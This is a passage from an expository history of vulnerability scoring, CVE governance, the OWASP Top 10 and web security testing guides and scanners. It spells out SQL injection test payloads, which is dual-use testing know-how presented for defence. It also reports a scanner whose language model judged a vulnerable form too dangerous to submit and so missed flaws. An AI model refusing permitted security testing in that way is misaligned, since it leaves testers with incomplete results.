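C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if the harm is high and 0 if there is none. The other four values describe how easy the attack is. They are highest when the attacker can attack over the internet (0.85) and needs no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85).

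If such an attack lets a stranger take over a server completely, its impact is 5.87 and its exploitability is 3.89, so the score is 9.8. If it can only crash the server, the impact falls to 3.60 and the score to 7.5.

That difference depends on a correct description, and the vendor usually writes the first one. On June 30, 2026, Citrix disclosed CVE-2026-8452, a flaw in equipment that handles companies' network traffic. It described the flaw as a memory error that could cause "denial of service". On August 14, researchers at watchTowr showed that the flaw let a stranger run any program on the device, and attackers were installing tools for remote control. Companies that relied on Citrix's wording gave the flaw too low a priority for about six weeks.

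The formula's weights are a committee's judgement rather than measurements of harm, and version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on expert rankings. The basic score also doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw. Buyers and regulators have still found a single number convenient, and the payment card industry uses it to decide whether a merchant passes a scan. CISA has moved away from the score, and its deadlines for federal agencies now depend on factors such as whether an attack can be automated. In late August 2026, it added eleven flaws to its list of those under attack and gave agencies three days to fix six of them and fourteen days to fix the other five.

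### Schemes that lapsed

The Web Application Security Consortium, a volunteer group, published its Threat Classification in 2004. It sorted 24 kinds of attack on websites into six groups, such as attacks on authentication and attacks that execute commands. A second version in 2010 described 34 attacks and 15 weaknesses. Nobody announced the project's end, but no third version followed, most likely because CWE now covered the weaknesses in more detail and had paid staff, while the volunteers had other work. ZAP, a free web scanner, still prints the consortium's number next to the CWE number in its reports.

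OASIS, an industry body that publishes data formats, approved the Application Vulnerability Description Language in 2004. A scanner could use this format to describe a flaw to a web application firewall, a filter that could then block attacks on the flaw until a programmer fixed it. Makers of both products had to write new software and agree on a detailed description of a web flaw, something CVE had deliberately not required. Five small security companies had proposed the format, but larger companies had bought all five by the end of 2007, and the format lost its sponsors before it gained many users. A second OASIS committee, on classifying and describing web application flaws, never produced an approved standard.

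The Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) was the closest thing CVE had to a rival. It grew out of discussions among rain.forest.puppy and others at hacker conferences in 2002, and opened to the public in 2004. Volunteers gave each flaw an OSVDB number and recorded much of what MITRE had refused to include, such as fixes and classifications. They also covered many flaws that CVE had missed.

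All this took a great deal of work, and few people helped. The maintainers complained that security companies copied the data in bulk without paying, and they closed the public database in April 2016, saying that the industry did not want to support it. A commercial database that had grown out of the same work continued. OSVDB struggled because it had no way to make the companies that used its data pay, and no government contract.

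MITRE could not repeat its success with CVE on a closely related problem, naming the suspicious events that intrusion detection systems report. In 2002 it was drafting a Common Intrusion Event List, informally "a CVE for intrusion detection", but the list never became an established standard. Martin and colleagues had expected this to be harder than CVE because there were more kinds of event than of vulnerability, and products described events at very different levels of detail.

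### Who pays and who decides

The US government has always been CVE's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025 MITRE warned CVE's board that its own contract was about to expire. After an outcry, CISA funded an 11-month extension at the last minute, to March 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reported. Meanwhile, some board members had announced a non-profit that could take over the programme (Security Boulevard, *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’*, 2025).

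CISA replied in September 2025 that the job "belongs to this agency". It argued that private organisations have conflicts of interest and would put shareholders ahead of national security. That objection is fair for a company that sells vulnerability data but weaker for a non-profit, which has no shareholders. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a catalogue that several governments would fund and govern.

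In 2026 two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to write the programme into law through an amendment to the annual defence bill. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member and former CISA official, explained the text for runZero (2026):

| | Now | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates CVE | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | The US government, through CISA |
| Board | 21 members and three liaisons; it governs itself | At most 15 members |
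| CISA's power over the board | Three of the 24 seats, and control of the money | Its director appoints the rotating members, but can remove members only for specific causes |
| Money | Year to year | Available until spent |

Beardsley had waited years for better data and an updated website, and liked the prospect of a board with real authority over MITRE. But if CVE became an explicit arm of the US government, other countries might start their own numbering systems and bring back the confusion of 1998. Beardsley still saw reason for optimism, because other countries readily cooperate with NASA and the US weather agency.

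CISA officials thought the proposal could make the programme more stable but warned against rules that would make it hard to adapt, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. Accounts differ on how the amendment moved through committee, but the House had not voted on it by August. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, one of CISA's three representatives on the board, was leaving the agency.

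Critics call CVE a "single point of failure", according to *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026). The European Union has its own vulnerability database, but it is built on CVE numbers, so it would not fully replace CVE if the numbering stopped.

### More records, uneven quality

The CVE programme published more than 67,000 new records between January and September 18, 2026, and one forecast put the year's total at 96,000 (gHale, 2026, *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*). At that rate, it adds as many entries every thirty hours or so as the whole first list contained. There are more numbering authorities than before, and AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the growth in records does not mean that software is getting worse at the same rate.

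The extra records are a particular problem for the National Vulnerability Database, because somebody has to analyse each one. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier. NIST had already cut back its analysis sharply in February 2024, and thousands of records piled up without scores or lists of affected products. In August 2026 it asked the public how to modernise the database, as Edwards (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*.

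To improve CVE itself, CISA published a "quality" framework in September 2026 that covers governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. The experts interviewed in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) liked the aims but doubted the plan. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said the programme could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but did not publish the results.

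Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on identifying commercial software, said the framework ignored the most important problem. A large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the software they affect, so a company cannot automatically check them against the programs it runs. The gap dates from 1999, when Mann and Christey left affected systems out of their design because they thought nobody would agree on how to record them. This omission helped get rival vendors to sign up, but users now need a computer to read the records, which a person could once have looked through by hand.

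The board is also working out what to do about flaws that AI systems find. It has a pilot scheme for frontier AI researchers to act as numbering authorities under the existing rules. At its August meeting, the board discussed how to handle duplicate findings and who should get credit, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Both questions have existed since the list began, but they come up more often when several teams can point similar models at the same code. The board asked a small group to recommend changes or confirm that none were needed.

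## The OWASP Top 10

CVE did little for programmers who built their own company's website, because their mistakes rarely received a CVE number. A project for them began on a mailing list in September 2001, when someone suggested writing an industry-standard method for testing web applications. Mark Curphey agreed to coordinate the work and, after discussing it with others, expanded it to cover design, development and a standard set of attack categories. He announced the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) on September 24 in an email that OWASP reproduces on its history page.

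The project had a "quick and dirty" website and no webmaster. Curphey hoped that security companies would build services on the results, but wanted a licence that would stop them from passing off the work as their own. OWASP is now a non-profit foundation with an elected volunteer board, and the W stands for "Worldwide". Companies can sponsor it, though it does not endorse their products. Most of the work happens in separate projects. According to TechBeacon, project leaders rather than the foundation made each project's main decisions in 2017.

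### A list without statistics

Jeff Williams, chief executive of the consultancy Aspect Security, wrote the first Top 10 in 2002, and OWASP released it on January 13, 2003. In the press release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) complained that many organisations spent heavily on securing their networks but forgot about the applications. Steve Christey, the editor of CVE, said in the same release that customers could use the list to hold vendors to a "minimum set of expectations".

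Experts chose the ten vulnerabilities on the list. On a background page for the 2004 update, OWASP called identifying the top vulnerabilities a "virtually impossible task". There were no reliable statistics, and people disagreed about whether web application security meant only the code a company wrote itself or also the libraries and servers underneath. The volunteers looked for groups of flaws that were closely related, common and could be fixed in similar ways. They listed the ten in no particular order because nobody could tell which posed the greatest risk overall.

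OWASP expected to update the list every year. It has published eight editions in 22 years:

| Edition | Evidence | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Experts' judgement | First list |
| 2004 | Experts' judgement | Refined categories |
| 2007 | CVE records and judgement | Added cross-site request forgery (CSRF) |
| 2010 | Test results from security firms | Ranked by risk, not just by how common a flaw was |
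| 2013 | Test results from security firms | Added components with known vulnerabilities |
| 2017 | About 114,000 applications and a survey | Dropped CSRF; added insufficient logging |
| 2021 | More than 500,000 applications and a survey | Added insecure design; merged cross-site scripting into injection |
| 2025 | More than 2.8 million applications and a survey | Widened outdated components to the whole software supply chain |

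In a CSRF attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended, such as an order to transfer money.

### How the list became a requirement

OWASP meant the list to make developers and managers aware of common mistakes. But it was short, free and easy to name in a contract, and customers who could not judge a website's security could still ask whether it had any of the ten problems. *OWASP Top 10* (Williams and Wichers, 2017) lists the payment card industry's standard, a US Defense Department agency and the Federal Trade Commission among those that referred to it. Scanner makers sorted their tools' findings by its categories. The list also influences supplier questionnaires and purchasing decisions, according to *OWASP Top Ten 2025*, a guide from the security vendor Reflectiz.

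In the final 2017 edition, OWASP (2017) acknowledged that the list had become "the de facto application security standard". It told organisations that needed a "true standard" to use its Application Security Verification Standard instead. But it also said it had written the ten items to be testable, to help companies adopt them.

OWASP no longer makes that claim, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), an analysis by the penetration tester Dominik Holzapfel. OWASP now describes the list as an awareness document and the bare minimum for a test. Holzapfel thinks it is a mistake to request or sell a penetration test "according to the Top 10", because the list leaves out many flaws that an attacker could use.

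An outside tester can't check everything on the list either. One category covers whether a company logs attacks and raises an alarm, but testers often work on a copy of the site, where logging may differ, and usually cannot see the server's records. Another category, insecure design, covers decisions made before anyone wrote the code, and an outsider often cannot tell a bad design from a programming mistake. Holzapfel considers only three of the ten categories highly relevant to a regular penetration test: access control, injection and authentication. A supplier who relies on such a test promises too much by describing a site as "tested against the OWASP Top 10".

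### The 2017 dispute

Because so many buyers relied on the list, anyone selling a remedy for a security risk stood to make money if that risk was included. In April 2017 Williams and Dave Wichers, who had led the project from the start, released a draft with a new category called "Insufficient Attack Protection". They argued that most applications could not detect, block or respond to attacks. A second new category, "Underprotected APIs", covered the interfaces that mobile apps and other programs use to communicate with a server.

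Williams was by then co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold software that runs inside an application and blocks attacks. He explained the attack protection category and recommended the company's product in the same paragraph of Contrast Security's *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10* (2017). Contrast had also supplied one of the 11 large datasets behind the draft, and OWASP (2015) had welcomed the company as a sponsor.

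Security blogger juerkkil (2017) wrote that the company had lobbied the category onto the list. CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017) reported accusations on Twitter of corruption and nepotism. Johansson (2018) recalled in *OWASP Top 10 2017* that some critics said both new categories amounted to "failure to buy a tool".

Waratek sold the same kind of software as Contrast and could have benefited from the new category, but asked OWASP to remove it. Waratek argued that the lack of a product is not a vulnerability and that even the appearance of a conflict of interest would damage OWASP's credibility.

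The idea itself had supporters. In *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts*, raesene (2017) did not think the category required special products, since almost every application already protects itself a little by locking an account after several wrong passwords. Miessler (2017), who had led other OWASP projects, loved the category but disliked its name and wanted the draft to stop promoting specific companies and products.

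In *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams (2017) replied that anyone could contribute data and that more than 20 vendors sold such tools. He added that Contrast benefited far more from the established categories, such as SQL injection, and that experts had previously added items before the data supported them, including CSRF in 2007. In a post published by OWASP (2017), its senior employee for projects defended the draft as the most open so far and reported seeing no violation of the rules.

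That defence did not answer Waratek's objection. The rules allowed a company officer to help write a list that helped sell the company's product, so the objection did not depend on Williams's motives or on anyone breaking a rule.

In late May Williams and Wichers handed the project to Andrew van der Stock, a long-time volunteer who worked for the software company Synopsys. Van der Stock brought in three colleagues. Volunteers agreed on several changes at a summit in June, which OWASP (2017) summarised afterwards, and the new team set out its plans in August in a post on the blog of OWASP (2017):

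- The project would have at least two leaders, from different firms.
- Eight categories would come from contributed data and two from a survey of practitioners.
- The team would work in public, so that anyone could trace a change or reanalyse the data.
- Developers had to be able to fix every listed problem without paid tools.

The team reopened the call for data and released the final edition on November 20, without either of the disputed categories. More than 500 people had answered the survey. Their top two choices, exposure of personal data and broken access control, were already on the list because of the test data, so the two places set aside for survey choices went to insecure deserialization, in which a program rebuilds data that an attacker has altered, and insufficient logging and monitoring.

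Like the category that caused the dispute, the logging category concerns companies that fail to notice attacks. Van der Stock admitted in the release announcement from OWASP (2017) that many people saw it as a missing control rather than a weakness. But practitioners had voted for this category, and a company could improve its logging without buying the type of product Contrast sold.

### How the team ranks the categories

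The 2017 formula is simple enough to work out by hand. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) describes three factors for likelihood and one for technical impact, each on a scale from 1 to 3:

`risk = (prevalence + detectability + exploitability) / 3 × impact`

Cross-site scripting scored 3 on every likelihood factor and 2 for impact, for an overall score of 6. Injection was less common, with a 2 for prevalence, but it ranked first because it scored 3 on everything else, for an overall score of 8. Only the prevalence scores came from test data. The team used its own judgement for the other scores and settled the order in a meeting of about five hours.

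The team has since replaced some of that judgement with measurements. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) describes the current method:

1. Security firms and tool vendors report how many applications they tested and how many had each CWE weakness at least once. An application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four, because automated tools list every instance while human testers tend to report a repeated flaw once.
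2. The team works out what share of the applications had each weakness. This is called the *incidence rate*.
3. It groups the weaknesses into categories, preferring causes, such as misconfiguration, to symptoms, such as leaked data. The 2025 list has 248 weaknesses in ten categories, with no more than 40 in any of them.
4. It looks up CVE records for each weakness and averages their CVSS scores for ease of attack and technical impact.
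5. It ranks 12 candidate categories from these figures and lets the survey promote two.

Software supply chain failures ranked third in 2025. These are problems that come from software a company did not write, such as an outdated library or a build tool that someone has tampered with. A narrower version of this category entered the list in ninth place in 2013, stayed there in 2017 and rose to sixth in 2021.

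In the November 2025 draft, the category had the highest average incidence rate, at 5.19%, as the security company Socket (2025) reported. It also had the fewest occurrences in the data. The rate could still be high because it covers only applications tested for these weaknesses, and few contributors could test for them. The category's average scores for ease of attack and impact were also the highest, but they came from 11 of the roughly 175,000 CVE records used for the whole list. The survey result was clearer, with half of the respondents ranking the category first. The measurements also supported a high ranking, but they rested on little data, so the survey was probably the main justification.

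Incidence rates don't explain the rest of the order either. Broken access control ranked first with an average rate of 3.73%, while cryptographic failures ranked fourth with 3.80%. OWASP's introduction describes the factors behind the ranking but gives no formula for combining them, so readers can't recompute the order from it.

### From specific bugs to broad risks

Most of the problems on the 2003 list are still there in some form:

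| 2003 category | Where it is in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Unvalidated parameters | Mostly in injection (5th) |
| Broken access control | Broken access control (1st) |
| Broken account and session management | Authentication failures (7th) |
| Cross-site scripting | Injection (5th) |
| Buffer overflows, a kind of memory error | Among the issues that narrowly missed the list |
| Command injection | Injection (5th) |
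| Error handling problems | Mishandling of exceptional conditions (10th) |
| Insecure use of cryptography | Cryptographic failures (4th) |
| Remote administration flaws | No category of their own |
| Server misconfiguration | Security misconfiguration (2nd) |

The other four places in 2025 belong to supply chain failures, insecure design, integrity failures, and logging and alerting failures.

By NVISO's count, OWASP has added 12 categories to the Top 10 and removed only seven, so it has had to merge others to make room. In 2017 van der Stock defended keeping cross-site scripting separate from injection, arguing that the two need different fixes and that cross-site scripting would crowd out discussion of other kinds of injection. The team merged the two categories in the next edition.

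Technology has changed the ranking too. Holzapfel writes that modern frameworks, the ready-made code that most sites now run on, protect against SQL injection so well that developers almost have to make an effort to introduce it. The same frameworks have many settings that developers can get wrong, which helps explain the rise of misconfiguration.

In *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, Muhammad, Poll and Vranken ask whether the shift from specific to generic categories makes the list worse at raising awareness and harder to act on. Their breakdown of insecure design includes uploads of dangerous files, timing errors between two operations, and passwords stored without encryption, all of which few programmers would guess from the name. MITRE notes that OWASP's groupings include some CWE entries too general for this purpose, and plans to work with OWASP to improve them.

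OWASP replies that a list of ten individual weaknesses would not suit every programming language, and that testers often file the same flaw under different CWE numbers. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), thinks it is more useful to tell developers that they have a configuration problem than that they are leaking data. These are good reasons to use broad categories in a training course, but they are less help to a supplier whose contract forbids any weakness in the Top 10, because no test can show that a website is free of "insecure design".

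### What the data leave out

OWASP concedes that its data mostly reflect what automated tools can find. Several of the companies that contributed in 2025, including Contrast, Veracode and Semgrep, sell such tools, so vendors still influence the list through what their products detect. Contrast Security (2021) also pointed out that OWASP had no way to account for false alarms in the 2021 data.

Brian Glas, an OWASP Top 10 project leader, argues that a list based purely on data would only reflect the past, according to Kapernikov. OWASP addresses this mainly through its survey of practitioners. But a survey records what practitioners worry about, which may depend on recent headlines as much as on what they find in their work. In 2025 the team had no data showing that AI-generated code caused significantly more risk than human-written code. It put the subject in a "next steps" section outside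 the ten, as longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* reported.

The order also depends on what gets counted. MITRE publishes a list of 25 dangerous weaknesses, based on the number of CVE records. Its 2025 edition put cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and CSRF third. OWASP, which counts affected applications, put the category containing cross-site scripting and SQL injection fifth. Muhammad and colleagues also attribute the difference to flaws that never appear in CVE.

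Another complaint is that the list hardly changes. In 2017 Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, told CyberScoop that each new generation of web developers was repeating the mistakes of 2003. Glas replies that OWASP waits three or four years between editions to give the industry a stable baseline. Bader takes the stable categories as evidence that the community identified the persistent problems correctly. Bader may be right, but that doesn't explain why the problems persist, which is what Moussouris was asking.

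CSRF is the best evidence that the list can help. Van der Stock added it in 2007 without data, believing that nearly every application was vulnerable. By 2017 testers found it in about 5% of applications, which van der Stock called a sign of the list's success. Williams and Wichers credited greater awareness among developers and the automatic defences that many frameworks had added. The list may have encouraged framework developers to add those defences, but the 2007 figure was a guess and nobody has measured how much the list contributed to the decline.

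Access control has been much harder to fix. A framework can block CSRF for everyone who uses it, but it has no built-in rule for which of a company's employees should see which records. Testing it is difficult for the same reason. According to a comment quoted by longform.social, most people scan an application as an ordinary user, and perhaps as an administrator, when it may have twenty roles.

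## Testing guides for web applications

The OWASP Top 10 warns developers that access control often fails, but it doesn't explain how to test it on a site with twenty kinds of user. Testing guides are meant to explain this, and several groups published them between 2000 and 2011, partly because clients who paid for a penetration test had little idea what the testers would do.

### Five guides

Herzog released the first version of the free Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM) in December 2000, and then founded a non-profit, the Institute for Security and Open Methodologies (ISECOM), which ran courses and certified testers based on the manual (ISECOM, 2003). The manual covers much more than websites. Its third edition deals with buildings, staff, telephones and wireless links as well as data networks, according to Ubuntu User's *OSSTMM 3.0 Released* (2010).

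In December 2004 another non-profit, the Open Information Systems Security Group (OISSG), released a draft of an even larger guide, the Information Systems Security Assessment Framework (ISSAF), which ran to more than a thousand pages. Thayer (2004) replied on a mailing list, "Who are these people and why do I care?" Ten months later, OISSG was still appealing for volunteers (Herrera 2005, *OISSG call for participation*). When the second draft came out in April 2006, Zanero (2006) asked how it differed from "the more established OSSTMM".

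According to its *FAQ*, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) began in early 2009 with a discussion among testers about whether penetration tests were worth anything. Its founders included the heads of two testing firms. One founder complained in Infosec Institute's *Penetration testing* that, without a definition, the term had been "polluted" and its value reduced. The standard's seven sections cover, in order, the first conversations with the client, gathering information, working out who might attack and how, looking for flaws, exploiting them, seeing how much further the testers can get, and writing the final report.

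NIST took a more modest approach. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote its Special Publication 800-115 to replace a 2003 guide. They describe the main techniques, with the benefits and limitations of each, and call the result an overview rather than a complete testing programme.

The OWASP guide is the only one of the five written specifically for web applications. It began in 2003 with Dan Cuthbert among its editors, and a checklist and a first full version followed in 2004. Eoin Keary took over in 2005 and turned it into a wiki, and Matteo Meucci led the later editions, according to OWASP's *Testing Guide Frontispiece* (2014). Volunteers do most of the work, though OWASP supported the 2008 edition through its Summer of Code grant programme.

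| Guide | Who produced it | Terms of use | Last major edition | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSSTMM | Herzog and volunteers, through ISECOM | Free to copy, but not to sell or alter | 2010 | Still linked to ISECOM's certificates |
| ISSAF | OISSG's volunteers | Free to download | Second draft, 2006 | Abandoned |
| PTES | Working testers | Free to copy and alter | About 2011 | Firms borrow its seven stages |
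| SP 800-115 | NIST and a consultancy, at public expense | Free to copy | 2008 | Still NIST's current edition |
| OWASP guide | Volunteers, through OWASP | Free to copy and alter | 2020 | Version 5.0 in preparation |

### An SQL injection test

The OWASP guide consists of short entries, each with an identifier. WSTG-INPV-05, the fifth test of how a site handles input, covers SQL injection. The numbers can change between editions, so OWASP recommends adding the version, as in WSTG-v42-INPV-05. A client who finds that code in a report can look up what the tester was supposed to do.

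The entry has two objectives, which Hackinglife's *Testing for SQL Injection* reproduces. The tester should find the places where injection is possible, then assess how serious it is and how much access it gives. The steps are easier to follow on an example, such as the phone directory page that rain.forest.puppy described in 1998:

1. The tester lists every input that might reach the database, including hidden form fields and cookies.
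2. The tester changes one input at a time and keeps the others constant, so that any difference in the response can be traced to that input.
3. The tester adds a quotation mark to the phone number: `5551212'`. If the database reads this as part of its command, the stray mark breaks the command and the page may show a database error.
4. If no error appears, the tester sends `5551212 AND 1=1` and then `5551212 AND 1=2`. A vulnerable page finds the phone's owner the first time and nobody the second time, because the database has evaluated both conditions.
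5. If the page looks the same whatever happens, the tester can tell the database to wait: `5551212 WAITFOR DELAY '0:0:10'`. A response that arrives ten seconds late suggests that the database obeyed.

CISA's *Practical SQLi Identification* explains that a slow connection could also cause a delay, so tools repeat the last step with different waiting times and compare the results with normal requests. The entry, as reprinted by G5 Cyber Security, lists two more techniques. The tester can attach a second query, so that its results appear on the page alongside those of the first, or have the database send the results through another channel, as in rain.forest.puppy's trick of emailing them.

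A safe page treats all these inputs as odd phone numbers and either finds no match or rejects them. If the page fails the test, the fix is a parameterised query.

A second tester can therefore send the same text to the same input and compare the responses. The first step, finding every input, is harder to repeat because a tester who never opens a page can't test the inputs on it.

### Requirements that a website can fail

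A tester can follow WSTG-INPV-05 carefully, find nothing and still have missed a flaw. The entry describes the work a tester should do, so a clean result is evidence that the tester did that work. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) instead sets requirements for the website itself. It requires database queries to use parameters or an equivalent protection, and a reviewer who can read the code can point to a query that breaks this rule.

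OWASP first published the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) in 2008. Companies were selling security checks that varied widely in coverage and rigour, and OWASP wanted to make them more comparable. Version 5.0, released in May 2025, has about 350 requirements in 17 chapters, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. Each requirement has a number such as v5.0.0-6.2.1, which gives the version, chapter, section and requirement. The standard has three levels, and a site that aims for a higher level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

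*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a requirement becomes a test. Requirement 2.1.7 of an earlier version of the standard said that a site must check new passwords against a list of passwords leaked in past breaches. The paper turns this into an eleven-step test for a medical records system. The tester logs in as an administrator, creates an account with the username "Hedwig" and the password "Passw0rd", and clicks "Save". The system should refuse, because that password is among the 10,000 most common. Two testers who follow these steps should rarely disagree about whether the system passed.

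Other requirements were harder to check. Yardeni (2026) explains in *What's new in ASVS v5* that the team dropped the requirements about architecture for version 5.0 and focused on properties of the finished product rather than the process behind it. The team also made the first level easier to reach. OWASP had called that level "the bare minimum that any application should strive for", but the levels now depend on risk, and the team no longer expects testers to check the first one entirely from outside.

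SoftwareMill's *What's new in ASVS 5.0* reports that the new version also dropped its direct links to CWE weakness types, because some were ambiguous and some requirements did not match any single type. Anyone with tests written for the previous version needs a conversion document to see which requirements were moved, merged or removed.

Numbered requirements make it easier for a company to decide which apps to allow. Google has required outside developers whose apps send users' Gmail data to the developers' own servers to pass a Cloud Application Security Assessment, which took its requirements from the ASVS. A developer who doesn't pass can lose access to the data. Basing such a scheme on a testing guide would be much harder, because Google would have to judge how thoroughly each tester had looked. Google used only some of the ASVS requirements, so an app that passed had not necessarily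 met all the requirements for any ASVS level.

### What scanners and testers miss

Scanners automate part of the testing that the guides describe. In 2010 two groups of researchers measured how well scanners worked. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, built WackoPicko, a working site for sharing and selling photos, and planted 16 vulnerabilities in it. They ran 11 scanners, some free and one priced at up to $32,500, first with only the site's address, then with a login added, and finally with a person browsing to the vulnerable pages while the scanner recorded the route.

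| Planted vulnerability | Scanners that found it with any amount of help |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting in the search page | 11 of 11 |
| SQL injection in the login form | 11 |
| Cross-site scripting stored in the guestbook | 10 |
| Cross-site scripting behind a form made with Flash, a browser plug-in | 6 |
| Running a program file chosen by the attacker | 4 |
| Reading private files on the server | 4 |
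| Cross-site scripting behind a form that a script generates | 3 |
| Commands inserted into a password check | 1 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 |

The scanners made 50 of a possible 176 detections, or 28%. No scanner found more than six of the vulnerabilities, while a group of students with average security skills found 15. Price was a poor guide to quality. In the researchers' scoring, which gave more points for vulnerabilities that were harder to find, the £125 tool Burp tied with one that cost at least $6,000.

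The scanners missed many vulnerabilities because they never reached the vulnerable pages. They had to upload a picture to find one and create an account to find another. But even a scanner that could reach every page would have missed some flaws. WackoPicko let customers apply the same coupon repeatedly until an order cost nothing, and a program can't recognise this as a flaw without information about what a discount is for. One scanner guessed the administrator's username and password, both "admin", and logged in, but apparently did not detect that the login had succeeded.

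Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, tested eight leading scanners on a site they had built and on old versions of popular applications with known flaws. They chose not to publish comparisons between products. As a group the tools showed promise, but many missed stored attacks, in which the site saves hostile text that takes effect later, often on another page. To detect these attacks, a scanner has to connect what it submitted in one place with what happens in another.

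In a third test from that year, scanners found on average 43.3% of the planted cross-site scripting flaws that appeared immediately but only 11.1% of the stored ones, according to slides by Durkee, *State of Web Application Security*. They found 59.7% of SQL injection flaws in forms but only 6.3% of those in cookies. Scanners did much better on WackoPicko's guestbook, where ten found the stored flaw, but five of those ten needed a login or a person to guide them.

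Later studies found similar problems. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) ran four website scanners on a test site with two SQL injection flaws. Only the free scanner ZAP found either flaw, catching the one in the customers' login page but missing the one in the administrators' login page.

Websites have also become harder to explore. In *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) ran seven scanners for eight hours each on nine current applications, looking only for cross-site scripting. ZAP and another established free tool, Wapiti, found nothing. The researchers' own scanner, SpiderSapien, looks for anything on screen that a person could click and uses a language model to fill in forms. It found 32 vulnerabilities in seven applications. The other six scanners together found 29 in three applications, including 24 that one tool found in a single program for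 running online shops.

These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many such flaws the nine applications contain. The comparison also comes from the developers of SpiderSapien, which performed best. In one application, SpiderSapien found two vulnerabilities in the first run and nine in the second. It had filled in the forms in a different order, and in the first run its language model had classified the vulnerable form as too dangerous to submit. A tester who reports only "scanned with SpiderSapien" therefore leaves out details that can affect the results.

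Elder and colleagues compared scanners with people. They tested OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code, in four ways:

| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Missed by the other three | Found per hour | Top 10 categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written tests based on the ASVS | 37 | 11 | 0.69 | 9 |
| Free exploration by a person | 185 | 157 | 2.22 | 7 |
| Scanners | 23 | 13 | 0.55 | 7 |
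| Tools that analyse the source code | 823 | 822 | 1.17 | 7 |

The hourly rates are a fairer comparison than the totals. Sixty-three students explored the system for three hours each, while the researchers gave the scanners recordings of only six tests to work from. The code analysis total also includes 233 findings of one type that the researchers considered less severe. Exploration had a much higher hourly rate than the other methods, although the students did it at the end of their course, when they already knew the system.

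The written tests were slow but covered the most categories, partly because the course required ten tests of logging, which few people would choose to explore unprompted. Each technique found vulnerabilities that the other three missed. That result is more useful than the exact ratio between the techniques, which may not hold elsewhere because the study covers one application and mostly inexperienced testers. A buyer who wants both breadth and depth should probably ask for a list of requirements and some hours of unscripted attack.

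### Why some guides lasted

The quality of ISSAF's entries doesn't explain why it was abandoned. In 2004, OISSG announced that each entry would have aims, prerequisites, a process, expected results and countermeasures. According to OWASP's *Releases*, OWASP didn't add objectives to all its tests until version 4.2, 16 years later. FutureLearn's *Information System Security Assessment Framework (ISSAF)* still praises the framework for linking each step to the tools that perform it.

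But those links needed constant upkeep, and ISSAF's volunteers had to maintain them across a thousand pages. OWASP's volunteers can correct one short test without changing the rest of the guide. They moved it from what a maintainer called "a cumbersome wiki platform" to GitHub, a site where programmers propose and review changes (victoria.dev, *OWASP Web Security Testing Guide v4.2 released*, 2020).

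OWASP also found new leaders when the old ones moved on, which was easier for a foundation with many projects than for a group formed to write one document. Cuthbert, who helped start the testing guide, is now one of three leaders of the ASVS, which has 141 contributors. Money seems to have mattered less. OWASP offered ASVS donors little more than a mention on its website, which lasted two years for a $3,000 donation and one year for $500.

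The OWASP guide's licence helped it spread by letting testers republish and adapt the entries. The SQL injection test appears on security firms' sites, for example in Y-Security's *Testing for SQL Injection* (2026). ISECOM allows people to copy the OSSTMM but not to publish an altered version, so a firm that wants to adapt a chapter for its clients has less reason to start from it.

Buyers and auditors can keep a document in use even when nobody updates it. SP 800-115 has not changed since 2008, but it carries the US government's name, and the 2013 edition of the payment card industry's standard cited it as an example of an accepted approach to penetration testing. Herzog had more trouble getting this kind of endorsement for the OSSTMM. He told Gasperson in *Open Source security manual and training for ethical hacking* that the US Treasury, Home Depot and IBM all used the manual, but organisations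 that used it were reluctant to talk about it.

PTES is still used, but more loosely. Triaxiom Security's *What is the Penetration Testing Execution Standard?* calls it "fairly dated" but says the firm still uses it within its own methods. The seven stages of PTES describe how to organise a job, which has changed much less than the technology. The OWASP guide goes out of date more easily because it gives detailed instructions for particular flaws. Its current stable version dates from December 2020, and in 2026 OWASP was still working on the next one.

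## The payment card industry's security standard

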